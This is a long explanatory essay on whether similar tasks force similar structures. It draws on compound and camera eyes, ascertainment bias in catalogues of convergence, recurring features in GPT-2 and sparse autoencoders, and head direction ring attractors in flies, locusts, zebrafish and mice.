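Facets often exceed the size that gives the sharpest image, and one possible reason is that an eye also needs enough light. Photons arrive at random. If a receptor catches $N$ of them on average in the time it takes to respond, the number varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. To notice that one point is brighter than another by a fraction $c$, the animal needs a difference of at least that size:

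$$cN \geq \sqrt{N}, \quad\text{so}\quad N \geq \frac{1}{c^2}.$$

A difference of 10 per cent takes about 100 photons, and a difference of 1 per cent takes 10,000.

Kirschfeld calculated that in an ordinary scene, each receptor in an insect's typical apposition eye catches about as many photons as one in a human eye, even though the insect's facets are tiny. The insect's receptor catches far fewer only when the light comes from a point source, such as a star. Some nocturnal moths have a different compound eye, the superposition eye, in which many facets send light to the same receptor. This brings in 100 to 1,000 times as many photons as a bee's or a person's eye. A formula based only on sharpness would not predict such an eye.

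Bright daylight imposes another limit, because each of the microvilli that detect light in a fly's photoreceptor can respond to only one photon at a time. Once most of them are responding, extra light hardly helps, and only more microvilli can make the signal clearer. Heras and Laughlin assume about 230 per micrometre of receptor, or nearly 80,000 in the longest blowfly receptors in their sample. Since clarity grows only with the square root of that number, a receptor must be four times as long to give a signal twice as clear.

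### Matching a neuron to its surroundings

The same approach can predict how a nerve cell should respond. The large monopolar cells behind a fly's photoreceptors signal contrast, or how much brighter or darker a point is than its surroundings. Each cell can produce only a limited number of distinguishable responses. If it is too sensitive, most strong contrasts produce the maximum response, so the cell can't distinguish them. If it is not sensitive enough, it wastes much of its range on contrasts the fly rarely sees.

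The cell conveys most information when it uses all its responses equally often. With four possible responses, equal use gives 2 bits per signal. If one response occurs 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the figure falls to about 1.36 bits. Equal use requires the response to a contrast $c$ to be

$$g(c) = g_{\max}\int_{-1}^{c} P(c')\,dc',$$

where $P$ is the probability of each contrast in the fly's surroundings and $g_{\max}$ is the largest response. In words, the response should be proportional to the share of contrasts in nature that are lower than $c$. The cell should therefore be most sensitive to the contrasts that are most common.

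Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, tested this on blowflies. He measured contrasts along horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation and calculated the ideal curve from them. He then recorded how the cells responded to sudden increases and decreases in light. The responses closely followed the curve.

This is a particularly good test because the shape of the curve came from trees and bushes, with no measurements of the neuron. The prediction applies only in bright light, where random variation in the number of photons matters little. Flies also move between places with different contrasts, and a fixed curve could match only one of them. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) gives the example of an animal that leaves a dense forest for an open field, and argues that efficient coding has to respond to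 such changes.

Atick applies the same principle to the mammalian retina. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to be similar, so an efficient retina should mostly signal differences between them. In dim light it should combine neighbouring signals instead, to reduce noise. Recordings from cats and monkeys show this kind of change as the light fades.

These results predict responses but not wiring, which limits their use in an argument about structure. Many circuits could produce Laughlin's curve, just as many jaws have the same kinematic transmission.

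### A path to the camera eye

Natural selection can't plan ahead, so even the best possible design can be out of reach. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, asked whether small improvements could turn a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue into a camera eye. The patch had a transparent outer layer, a layer of receptors and a layer of pigment. In their model, the patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows, and a lens forms as protein in the opening becomes denser. Each change lets the eye detect more spatial detail.

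They assumed that each generation changed some length, width or protein density by only 0.005 per cent. The whole sequence took about 364,000 generations. At that rate the changes compound to

$$1.00005^{364{,}000} \approx 80 \text{ million},$$

so the model allows for a very large total change, spread over many parts of the eye. With about one generation a year, it would take a few hundred thousand years.

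*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work was a theoretical calculation, although people often describe it as a simulation of evolution. Nilsson and Pelger did not simulate animals competing and reproducing. They assumed that selection always favoured more detail, that suitable variation was always available, and that the patch already had receptors and pigment. Their model also leaves out the nerve cells that an animal needs to use a better image. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* lets users change the model's settings, and preliminary results support the original estimate, but changing the settings can't test the assumptions built into the model.

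For the camera eye, Nilsson and Pelger's calculation supports Powell and Mariscal's third premise, that selection can reach the solution. It is not evidence that the camera eye is the only solution, because Nilsson and Pelger did not compare paths to different kinds of eye.

A lineage may not evolve a structure even when a path to it is available. *Nautilus*, a relative of squid, has a pinhole eye almost a centimetre across. Narrowing the pinhole sharpens the image but makes it dimmer. Even with the pinhole fully open, the image is six times dimmer than in an octopus or a fish. Land and Fernald think almost any crude lens would help, and can't explain why *Nautilus* has none.

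### Objectives chosen after the fact

Critics of optimality models object that a biologist can always make one fit the data by changing the assumed goal. If the facets of an insect's eye are too large for the sharpest image, the biologist can suggest that the insect needed more light, or, if they are too large even for that, that it was looking for mates. Each explanation may be true, but if the assumed goal can be changed to fit any facet size, the model does not predict facet size.

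Heras and Laughlin reduced this freedom by stating their choices and testing one general objective on many eyes. For each type of eye, they considered every way to divide a fixed amount of resources between lenses and photoreceptors, and looked for the designs that captured the most information per second. They measured resources as the volume of the eye plus an amount added for the energy that photoreceptors use. They compared the best designs with 28 eye regions from ten insect species.

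In most regions, the facets and the angles between them were larger than the model predicted. Heras and Laughlin accept that these eyes are not optimised for capturing information, at least according to their model. Most of the flies' photoreceptors had lengths within or close to the predicted range, but that range was wide. Nobody knows the energy surcharge accurately, and varying it can shorten the ideal photoreceptor by up to 90 per cent. More impressively, the model predicts longer photoreceptors in eyes with sharper sight, as the insects have. It also predicts much shorter photoreceptors in simple (single-chambered) eyes than in compound eyes that use the same resources. Spiders, which have simple eyes, have photoreceptors 10 to 90 micrometres long, compared with 60 to 1,100 in the insects.

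The model also shows why such tests are difficult. Many different designs perform within 5 per cent of the best one, and some of an eye's dimensions can vary up to threefold among them. Heras and Laughlin call this "bad news" for researchers who want to prove that eyes are optimal, but good news for insects, which can adapt an eye to a special task with little loss of performance. It also makes it harder to claim that a task forces one particular structure, because selection only weakly favours the best design over others that perform almost as well.

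Recent work on bees may provide another test. Barlow's formula implies that the finest detail a compound eye can see is proportional to $1/\sqrt{R}$, so an eye with half the radius should see about 30 per cent less sharply. But Adelaide University's *Bees see the world in more ways than previously thought* (2026) describes recordings from bumblebees and three solitary species which suggest that several bees smaller than honeybees have sharper sight. The formula could still hold if a small bee's eye has a flattened region with a large local radius, or if a honeybee's eye falls short of its limit. To find out, researchers would need to compare each species' facet diameters and angles with the recordings.

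### Why insects keep compound eyes

Insects' compound eyes are the hardest case to explain with a simple optimality argument. In Heras and Laughlin's model, a simple eye captures about 10 times as much information as a compound eye that uses the same resources when both are the size of a fruit fly's, and about 100 times as much when both are the size of a dragonfly's.

Insects may be stuck on a local optimum, where nearly every small change to a compound eye would make it worse, even though a camera eye would be better. In that case, the width of a facet is predictable only once a lineage has a compound eye, and history determines whether it has one.

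Yet arthropods do not seem to be completely limited to compound eyes. According to Land and Fernald, most biologists think the simple eyes of spiders evolved from compound eyes whose units came together under single lenses. Some insects have both kinds in one lifetime. Tiger beetle larvae hunt with simple eyes, which the beetle replaces with compound eyes as it matures. The receptors in the larval eyes are about 1.8 degrees apart, which is comparable to the sharpness of the adult's eyes. So at least some insects have the genes to build a good simple eye, and the adult's compound eye may have advantages that the model leaves out, such as a wide view from a thin layer on the surface of the head.

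## Counting the cases where the structure did not appear

Most catalogues of convergence list only the lineages that evolved a given structure. Biologists notice a striking likeness and look for more examples, but they rarely record the lineages that faced the same task and evolved something else. A list of animals that evolved a lens, for example, omits *Nautilus*, which lacks one but would probably see better with it. This selective recording causes ascertainment bias, the distortion that arises when people notice or record cases because they fit the claim.

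Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, writes that biologists generally cherry-pick examples of convergence and then look for something in the environment to explain them. Many animals that live in snowy places are white, for instance, and camouflage is the obvious explanation. But a list of white animals would leave out the snow flea, a dark, insect-like animal 1.5 millimetres long that walks on snow. It may be dark because it needs to absorb sunlight and has no predators to hide from.

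Lists of genes have the same problem. Orgogozo describes a catalogue of 1,008 cases in which researchers had traced an evolutionary difference to a gene. Of these, 611 involve 111 genes that were each found repeatedly. This repetition is weaker evidence than it seems that evolution is limited to a few genes, because researchers who study a new species often begin with a gene that explained the same trait in another species, and the catalogue leaves out the result if that gene turns out not to be involved. Orgogozo concludes that the catalogue cannot show how likely a trait is to involve a particular gene.

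A survey can count the cases where the expected change did not appear. Researchers examined 13 stickleback populations with a reduced pelvis and found deletions of the *Pitx1* enhancer in nine. The other four had lost pelvic structures without the deletion, so the deletion is common but not necessary. In laboratory evolution, researchers know the total number of populations from the start. In one experiment, eight yeast populations grew with little sulphate for about 200 generations. The researchers sequenced two clones from each, and 15 of the 16 had extra copies of *SUL1*, a gene for a protein that carries sulphate into the cell. The remaining clone had other changes in the same gene.

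### Which lineages faced the task?

A count of the lineages that evolved a structure leaves out how many lineages faced the task, and which lineages belong in that total depends on the claim. According to Powell and Mariscal, about 70 lineages have eyespots, and the vast majority never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. These lineages are evidence against the claim that eyespots tend to develop into eyes with lenses, but not against the claim that a sharp image requires a lens, because an animal with only eyespots does not form a sharp image. An eye that formed a sharp image with a mirror alone would be evidence against the second claim.

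Powell and Mariscal think the ratio of successes to failures matters little for Gould's thesis, since he doubted that certain outcomes would recur at all. A few truly independent successes are evidence against him, however many lineages failed. But a single clear exception refutes the claim that a task forces a structure.

They also doubt that anyone can count failures fairly, since a critic can always exclude a lineage for differing in some relevant way. Someone who argues that the task forces the structure can likewise dismiss each exception by saying its task was slightly different.

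### What five successes are worth

An invented example shows how much it matters when cases without the structure are left out. Suppose five lineages do a task and all five have the same structure. If the structure is necessary, this result was certain. If it is optional and each lineage had a probability of 0.5 of evolving it, the chance of five out of five is $0.5^5 = 1/32$. The likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the structure is necessary divided by its probability if the structure is optional, is therefore 32. Someone who had thought necessity one tenth as probable as the alternative should now think it about three times as probable.

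Now suppose that the list includes every success but only a fraction $r$ of the failures. If the structure is optional, a case on the list is a success with probability

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5r} = \frac{1}{1+r},$$

so five successes give a likelihood ratio of $(1+r)^5$.

| How the five cases were collected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Independent, all failures recorded | 32 |
| Independent, half of failures recorded | 7.6 |
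| Independent, one failure in ten recorded | 1.6 |
| Independent, no failures recorded | 1 |
| All failures recorded, but one shared cause behind all five | 2 |

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither hypothesis. If only successes can enter the list, every entry will be a success whether or not the structure is necessary, however long the list is. In the last row, the five outcomes count as a single case because of shared development.

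The ratio of 32 applies to only one rival hypothesis. If lineages evolve the structure 90 per cent of the time, the probability of five out of five is 0.59 and the ratio falls to 1.7, so five cases are hardly enough to distinguish a structure that always evolves from one that nearly always does.

It is often more useful to ask how common exceptions could still be. Let $q$ be the share of lineages that do the task with a different structure. After $n$ independent successes and no failures, the upper limit on $q$ at 95 per cent confidence is the value that satisfies

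$$(1-q)^n = 0.05.$$

For ten successes, $q$ is about 0.26, so up to 26 per cent of cases could still lack the structure. For two successes, the sharp camera eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, the limit is 78 per cent. Lowering it below 1 per cent would take 299 independent successes with no failures, far more than biologists have for any complex organ. If the list could not have included failures, it puts no upper limit on how often the structure is absent.

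### Traits that evolved only once

Some traits have only one known origin. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that biologists usually take this as a sign that the trait was unlikely to evolve. Its examples include the photosynthesis of cyanobacteria, which releases oxygen, and the complex cells of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. But a single origin may also mean that only one lineage faced the task, and one success in one attempt does not suggest that a trait was unlikely, as one success in a thousand would. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't Evolution Made Another Platypus* mentions the possibility that species with such traits live in unique environments.

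In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued that many supposedly unique traits evolved more than once, but that the evidence of the other origins is gone. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* describes his review of 23 innovations thought to be unique, including feathers, sex and the genetic code, and another 55 for comparison. The apparently unique ones tended to be older. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* explains that Vermeij attributed this to gaps in the fossil record, which make older repeated origins harder to recognise.

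Suppose that a trait evolved in five lineages and that each had a probability $s$ of leaving evidence that biologists can recognise. If they know of the trait at all, the chance that they know of only one origin is

$$\frac{5s(1-s)^4}{1-(1-s)^5}.$$

If a trait evolved five times, and each origin independently has probability $s$ of leaving evidence that survives, the trait will look unique when evidence of only one origin survives. Among traits with at least one surviving origin, the probability of this is about 8 per cent when $s$ is 0.6 and 61 per cent when $s$ is 0.2. A trait with five origins would therefore usually look unique if it was old enough for most of the evidence to have disappeared.

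The calculation shows that repeated origins lost from the record could explain the pattern, but it doesn't show that they happened. Lineages that did the same task with a different structure would have disappeared from the record too, so the gaps are not evidence that the task forces the structure.

Vermeij's later work suggests another possible reason why some old traits look unique, which is that they were. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* describes how he and Tracy Thomson catalogued 96 traits of molluscs, such as coiled shells and the toothed tongue. Of these, 46 first appeared in the group's first 96 million years, about one every 2 million years, and the rate then fell to about one every 9 million years. Vermeij now says that events at the start of a history are unique and that repetition comes later. He also points out that the fossils show only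 traits that succeeded.

An early success can also prevent later ones. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues this about phototrophy, the use of light for energy. Phototrophy evolved twice, once with chlorophyll-type pigments and once with retinal, a form of vitamin A. Organisms with these pigments then occupied the available ways of living on light, so any newcomer would have had to compete with them. If this is right, the many lineages that never evolved phototrophy had no comparable opportunity to do so and should not be counted as failed attempts. Competition could also have kept out a third workable method, so the absence of other methods is poor evidence that none would work. The two known methods show that the task does not require one particular pigment.

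### Neurons and features that recur in networks

Researchers who study artificial networks have compiled similar lists. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks learn the same features (properties of the input that a network represents) and the same circuits connecting them. They imagined something like a periodic table of circuits. Much of the early evidence consisted of cases where the same structure did appear, such as curve detectors found in several vision models.

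In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared all the neurons in five versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The versions had the same design and training data but different random seeds. They recorded how each neuron responded to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then matched every neuron in one version with the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. With so many candidates, some match will always look fairly good, so they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other version's neurons together.

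Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. In a smaller GPT-2, about 4 per cent did. Gurnee and colleagues chose conditions that favoured agreement, so they would expect no more of it between networks that differ in design or data. They also cite studies in which small networks learned different algorithms for the same task, and a list of universal features would omit those algorithms.

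The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison of five small GPT-2 models and classed 11.3 per cent of neurons as universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7 per cent at 0.5 and 2.4 per cent at 0.6. The share of neurons that are universal is also a poor measure of their importance. Switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas switching off all the others had little effect.

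The neurons that recur usually have a clear meaning. For example, some respond mainly to one letter of the alphabet and others to medical text. Researchers are most likely to notice and report neurons they can interpret, so their lists will exaggerate how common recurrence is. Suppose that 1.3 per cent of neurons recur, and that researchers can interpret 80 per cent of these but only 10 per cent of the rest. Among the neurons they can interpret, almost 10 per cent would recur, about seven times the true share.

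Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs the first network's activity from a few of them at a time. Like the fossil record, it can miss features that are there. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this by training 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of one GPT-2 model, changing only the autoencoder's seed.

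On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features recurred in nearly every run and 10 per cent in almost none. Two identical networks could therefore appear to differ in a quarter of their features, and researchers comparing networks need to allow for this before counting a missing feature as a real difference. The features that rarely recurred still lay in much the same region of the network's activity space each time, so whether they count as failures depends on whether the comparison is between individual features or between regions.

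Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the stable features were easier to interpret. But when they repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2, most of the stability disappeared, though features could still score high on an automatic test of interpretability. So a feature that is easy to interpret doesn't necessarily recur.

Dictionary size may introduce another bias. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70 per cent of the features had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. The paper's explanation is that a small dictionary captures the features most common in its training text, while larger ones add rarer features.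 If so, researchers who use small dictionaries mostly see the features most likely to recur.

High rates of agreement also depend on which cases are counted. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary for four language models and finds that 88 of 90 features represent the same concept in all four. That rate applies to the whole dictionary only if the 90 are a fair sample of it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) avoids the problem by describing each of 162 models with 50 dimensions and scoring all 8,100 for how consistently they recur in the other models. Dimensions that appear in only one model therefore stay in the count.

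### AI designs invented more than once

Human designers also arrive at the same ideas repeatedly. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 design traits that different research groups invented three or more times. Spiro counts five inventions of attention, which gives some parts of a network's input more weight than others, and five of each of four other traits. Spiro suggests that similar computational problems have a limited number of good solutions, in AI as in biology.

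The list is weak evidence for this, because a trait had to recur to be included. Spiro estimates that there are about 20 major research groups. If each group independently adopted each of 200 possible design ideas with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that at least three groups would adopt any given idea would be about 7.5 per cent. About 15 of the 200 ideas would then qualify for the list, even though none was necessary or better than the rest. When Spiro applied a stricter rule that required different fields of application and no shared authors, the count for attention fell from five to four, but researchers can still learn from papers outside their own field.

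Spiro's other data, which cover 125 named AI designs from 2012 to 2024, would allow a fairer test. For each design, researchers could record its task, how well it performed and whether it used attention. Designs that did equally well without attention would count as exceptions.

The paper also compiles ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change part of a network and measure the effect. In 568 experiments that removed a component, performance fell in 68 per cent, hardly changed in 19 per cent and improved in 13 per cent. So a component can be present in a successful design without being necessary. But the results depended heavily on how the experiments were found. None of the 140 that Spiro selected by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15.3 per cent of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. This is partly because the hand-picked set included only removals.

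### Recording the failures

The claim about fish and squid lenses shows what a better count would involve. Land and Fernald knew of no large aquatic eye with a uniform lens, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many eyes biologists had examined. A survey could proceed as follows:

1. Define the population before looking at any lenses, for example as all aquatic animals with eyes above a certain size and sight above a certain sharpness.
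2. Divide these animals into lineages that evolved such eyes independently, and choose lineages at random instead of starting with the famous ones.
3. Record the type of lens in every animal examined, including uniform lenses, unfamiliar designs and cases that are hard to classify.
4. Report how many animals the researchers examined, what they looked for and how often their method would have missed an exception.

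The definition in the first step limits the problem that Powell and Mariscal raise, because it prevents researchers from excluding a species after seeing that its lens doesn't fit the claim. If there are only a few independent lineages, researchers should examine them all.

The miss rate in the last step directly affects the result. If all ten lineages examined had graded lenses, and the researchers would have recognised any exception, up to 26 per cent of lineages could still have something else. If they would have recognised only half of the exceptions, the limit rises to 52 per cent.

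## Head direction circuits in insects and vertebrates

Nobody could yet do such a survey for brain circuits, because biologists have studied how animals keep track of direction in only a few species, mostly insects, rodents and larval zebrafish. But these circuits are useful as a test because nobody chose the likeness after the fact. Theorists described a possible mechanism, the ring attractor, in the 1990s, about 20 years before anyone watched a fly's brain behave like one.

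An animal's heading is the direction it faces relative to its surroundings. It can work out its heading from landmarks it can see. In darkness it has to remember its last heading and add each turn to it, so errors build up. Mammals have head direction cells, each of which is most active when the animal faces a particular direction.

### How a ring attractor works

A head direction circuit can be modelled as a circle of neurons, each standing for one direction. Neighbours excite one another, so a patch of activity persists after the input that started it ends. Broad inhibition stops the patch from spreading and suppresses any second patch. An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a network returns after a disturbance. Here the patch can rest anywhere on the circle, so the attractor is what *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (2026) describes as a continuous family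 of stable states.

When the animal turns, the patch of activity has to move around the ring. Another set of connections moves it by passing activity one place clockwise or anticlockwise, more strongly the faster the animal turns.

A simplified version of the equation that Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and colleagues (2024) use in *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* shows how these parts work together. For eight neurons with preferred directions $\theta_n$, 45 degrees apart,

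$$\frac{da_n}{dt} = -a_n + \sum_m W_{nm}a_m + u_n, \qquad W_{nm} = \tfrac{1}{4}\cos(\theta_n - \theta_m).$$

Here $a_n$ is a neuron's activity relative to its resting level, so it can be negative, and $u_n$ is the turning input. The first term makes activity die away. The weights $W_{nm}$ are positive between neighbours and negative between neurons on opposite sides, and the factor of a quarter makes their feedback exactly balance the decay.

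Suppose the animal faces 0 degrees and $a_n = \cos\theta_n$. With no turning input, the first two terms cancel and nothing changes. Now the animal turns, and each neuron receives excitation from the neighbour on one side and inhibition from the neighbour on the other, so $u_n = a_{n-1} - a_{n+1}$. After a time step of 0.1, the activities are:

| Preferred direction | Activity before | Turning input | Activity after |
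|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 1.00 | −0.61 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 225° | −0.71 | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| 270° | 0 | −1.41 | −0.14 |
| 315° | 0.71 | −1.00 | 0.61 |

The new values fit a cosine centred on 8 degrees, so the network has added a turn of 8 degrees to its stored heading. The pattern has also grown by 1 per cent. The full model prevents this growth by limiting how strongly neurons respond.

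### A moving patch in the fly's brain

The fly's compass is in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain. One of these, the ellipsoid body, is shaped like a doughnut. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head in place while the fly walked on a floating ball inside a screen, and imaged the neurons whose branches fill the doughnut. They saw a single patch of activity that moved around the doughnut as the fly turned. There was still only one patch when the screen showed two identical stripes, so the activity was not simply a picture of what the fly saw.

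In complete darkness, the patch of neural activity still followed the fly's turns, though it gradually drifted from the true heading. When the fly stood still in the dark, the stored direction sometimes lasted for more than 30 seconds. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a second population of neurons that carries the turning signals that move the patch.

These recordings could not show whether the imaged neurons sustain the patch or only copy it from somewhere else. Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017) by using light to activate a few of the neurons and create an artificial patch. The existing patch faded. When they switched the light off, the new patch settled at a natural strength and either stayed where it was or drifted slowly. In a network where all neurons only compete, the patch would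 jump to random places. The result shows that the imaged neurons are part of the mechanism that sustains the patch.

Many patterns of connections could in principle produce this behaviour. To distinguish between them, Kim and colleagues measured how much light it took to make the patch jump a quarter or half of the way round the ring. Both jumps took about the same amount, which favoured a pattern of narrow excitation and uniform inhibition over the cosine weights in the worked example.

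Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, later used electron microscopy to produce the first complete wiring diagram of the region, down to individual synapses. The evidence for a ring attractor is now stronger in the fly than in any other animal, because researchers have mapped the circuit's wiring, recorded its dynamics and intervened in it directly. They still disagree about details, such as which neurons supply the inhibition. At least two types could, and Chang, Huang and Lo (2023), in *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*, compare models based on different candidates.

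### Rings in mice

A mouse's head direction cells are scattered over several brain regions, and they have no known arrangement by direction that researchers could image. Researchers can instead look for a ring in the pattern of activity. They count how often each of $N$ neurons fires in a short interval and plot the counts as one point in a space with $N$ axes. Thousands of intervals give a cloud of points. Researchers then use a mathematical method called persistent homology to find any holes that remain in the cloud when it is blurred by different amounts.

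In seven mice, recordings from part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, produced a cloud shaped like a single twisted loop. The researchers labelled positions along the loop without using the mice's measured head angles. The labels closely matched those angles, apart from an arbitrary starting point and direction. Equal turns covered equal distances along the loop, as a circuit that adds up turns would need.

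Neurons that merely responded to a visible landmark would also trace a loop, so the stronger evidence comes from rapid-eye-movement sleep, when the mouse gets no directional information from the world. The activity stayed on the same loop and wandered along it. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* reports a similar loop in part of the mouse's cortex, both in waking and in this stage of sleep.

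Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, argue that researchers can now rigorously claim that brains build and use such attractors. For the mouse, their claim is about dynamics. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* notes that nobody has yet been able to measure the connections between mammalian head direction cells. The recorded cells might also be following a ring attractor elsewhere in the brain.

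### A compass of inhibitory cells in fish

Larval zebrafish are transparent enough for researchers to image large parts of the brain at once. In *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish* (2023), Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues imaged larvae whose heads were held still and whose tails were free to move. They found 50 to 100 neurons near the front of the hindbrain that lie roughly in a circle. A patch of activity moved around the circle when the fish made swimming movements to the left or right, and otherwise stayed in place for tens of seconds. Each movement shifted the patch by about 47 degrees, similar to the turn a free fish would make.

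The neurons' branches meet in a nearby structure, the interpeduncular nucleus. Petrucco and colleagues traced 19 neurons by electron microscopy and found that each sends its output to where cells on the opposite side of the circle receive their input. Opposite cells therefore seem to inhibit each other, though this is an inference from the positions of the branches.

All these compass cells are inhibitory, so the fish may have no local excitation of the kind in the textbook model. A ring attractor can do without it. In the worked example, subtract a constant from every weight:

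$$W_{nm} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\cos(\theta_n - \theta_m) - 1\right].$$

Now every weight is negative or zero. If all the neurons also receive a constant excitatory input of 3, the pattern $a_n = 1 + \cos\theta_n$ holds steady at any position. Neighbouring neurons support each other's activity only by inhibiting each other less than they inhibit distant neurons. Petrucco and colleagues suggest that another brain region, the habenula, could supply this excitation.

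Researchers first found that visual feedback had no effect on the patch in fish, which seemed to be a difference from flies. But *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) describes further work in which the fish's cells do receive visual input, in a flexible way that appears identical in principle to the fly's.

### Flies and locusts

The head direction circuits of the fly and the desert locust are both connected in a ring, although their anatomy differs. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled both circuits from the shapes of their neurons. The locust's ellipsoid body is an open crescent, so its neurons cannot form a physical ring there. The protocerebral bridge, another part of the circuit, has 18 compartments in the fly and 16 in the locust. The inhibitory cells receive input along the whole bridge in the fly,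 but only in certain compartments in the locust.

Combining neurons that act together reduces both the fly and locust circuits to a closed ring of eight units. The ring closes in the doughnut-shaped ellipsoid body in the fly, and through neurons that cross the midline of the protocerebral bridge in the locust. Bumblebees seem to close it through a third kind of connection.

After a sudden change of heading, the model of the fly's circuit settled in about half the time the locust model took. Giving the fly model the locust's inhibition made it about as slow. The locust model was more robust to irregular synapses, largely because of its extra feedback connections. Pisokas and colleagues suggest that the fly's faster circuit suits its rapid turns, while the locust's more stable circuit suits migration.

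This comparison is limited because the researchers assumed that neurons connect where their branches overlap, and they searched for synapse strengths that would produce a ring attractor. They showed only that the locust's circuit could be a ring attractor.

| | Fruit fly | Locust | Larval zebrafish | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass cells | Eight working units | Eight working units | 50 to 100 cells | Several thousand in one thalamic nucleus alone |
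| Layout | Closed ring | Open crescent | Circle in the hindbrain | Several regions, no known map |
| Inhibition | Separate cells, roughly equal all round | Separate cells, strongest on the far side | The compass cells themselves, strongest on the far side | Wiring not measured |
| Main evidence for an attractor | Artificial patches persist | Anatomy and a model | Patch persists between swims | Ring persists in sleep |

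All four appear to share a circular set of activity states. The evidence does not support a more specific claim, such as that a compass needs eight units or a physical ring.

### Could the likeness be inherited?

The four animals count as fewer than four independent cases. Insects inherited the central complex from a common ancestor. Pisokas and colleagues call the circuit potentially fundamental because it has lasted through 400 million years of separate evolution, but the two insects still represent only one origin. Fish and mammals probably share an origin too. Mammals have an inhibitory nucleus that contains head direction cells and develops from the same hindbrain segment as the fish's compass. In rodents, this nucleus also has connections to and from the interpeduncular nucleus.

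That leaves insects and vertebrates, and even their circuits may not have evolved independently. Strausfeld and Hirth (2013), in *Deep homology of arthropod central complex and vertebrate basal ganglia*, propose that the central complex shares an origin with the basal ganglia, structures that help vertebrates select actions. Both develop from the embryo's forebrain under a similar genetic programme, and both use inhibitory and dopamine-producing circuits to control behaviour. Damage to either causes similar disorders. Supporters think so many detailed resemblances are unlikely to have arisen by convergence. King's College London's *Strikingly similar brains of man and fly may aid mental health research* adds evidence from trace fossils, which may show that animals capable of selecting actions lived very early.

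*Decision-making and action selection in insects* replies that insects and vertebrates have evolved separately for so long that any mechanisms they share may still reflect general principles of decision-making. This is only partly convincing. Both lineages could have kept an inherited mechanism because it worked, even if other designs would have worked as well.

The location of the compass is a better reason to doubt that the proposal explains the rings. The proposal pairs the fly's compass region with the basal ganglia, but the compass is in the hindbrain in fish, and mammals have head direction cells in the brainstem, thalamus and cortex. The functional comparison in *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* (Fiore, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) also concerns how animals choose and maintain actions, which is a different task from storing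 a heading.

Some of the same researchers later identified a network of genes that defines a boundary behind the fly's forebrain (Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues, 2020, *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates*). But Strausfeld and Hirth trace the central complex to the forebrain, so this network does not link the fly's compass to the fish's.

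Under Powell and Mariscal's test, the proposal would weaken the case for convergence if the shared genes made the circuit a ring, but nobody seems to have shown that they do. An ancestor could have passed on a brain region, or the genetic basis of some cell types, without having a head direction circuit. The ring therefore probably evolved at least twice, but the evidence for independence is weaker than for the lens of a camera eye, because biologists know much less about how the circuits develop.

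### Does a compass need a ring attractor?

A circular code for heading is close to unavoidable. If every heading produces a different pattern of neural activity, and a small turn always produces a small change in the pattern, then a full turn must trace a closed loop that never crosses itself. This follows from the geometry of angles and holds for any kind of neuron. A computer can avoid the loop by storing heading as a number from 0 to 360, but only because the number can jump between 360 and 0 when the heading passes north.

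Finding a loop is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is a ring attractor. A ring attractor must also hold its activity in position on the loop without outside input and correct disturbances that push activity off the loop. An animal that could always see the sun would need neither property, since its neurons could update its heading from the sun at every moment.

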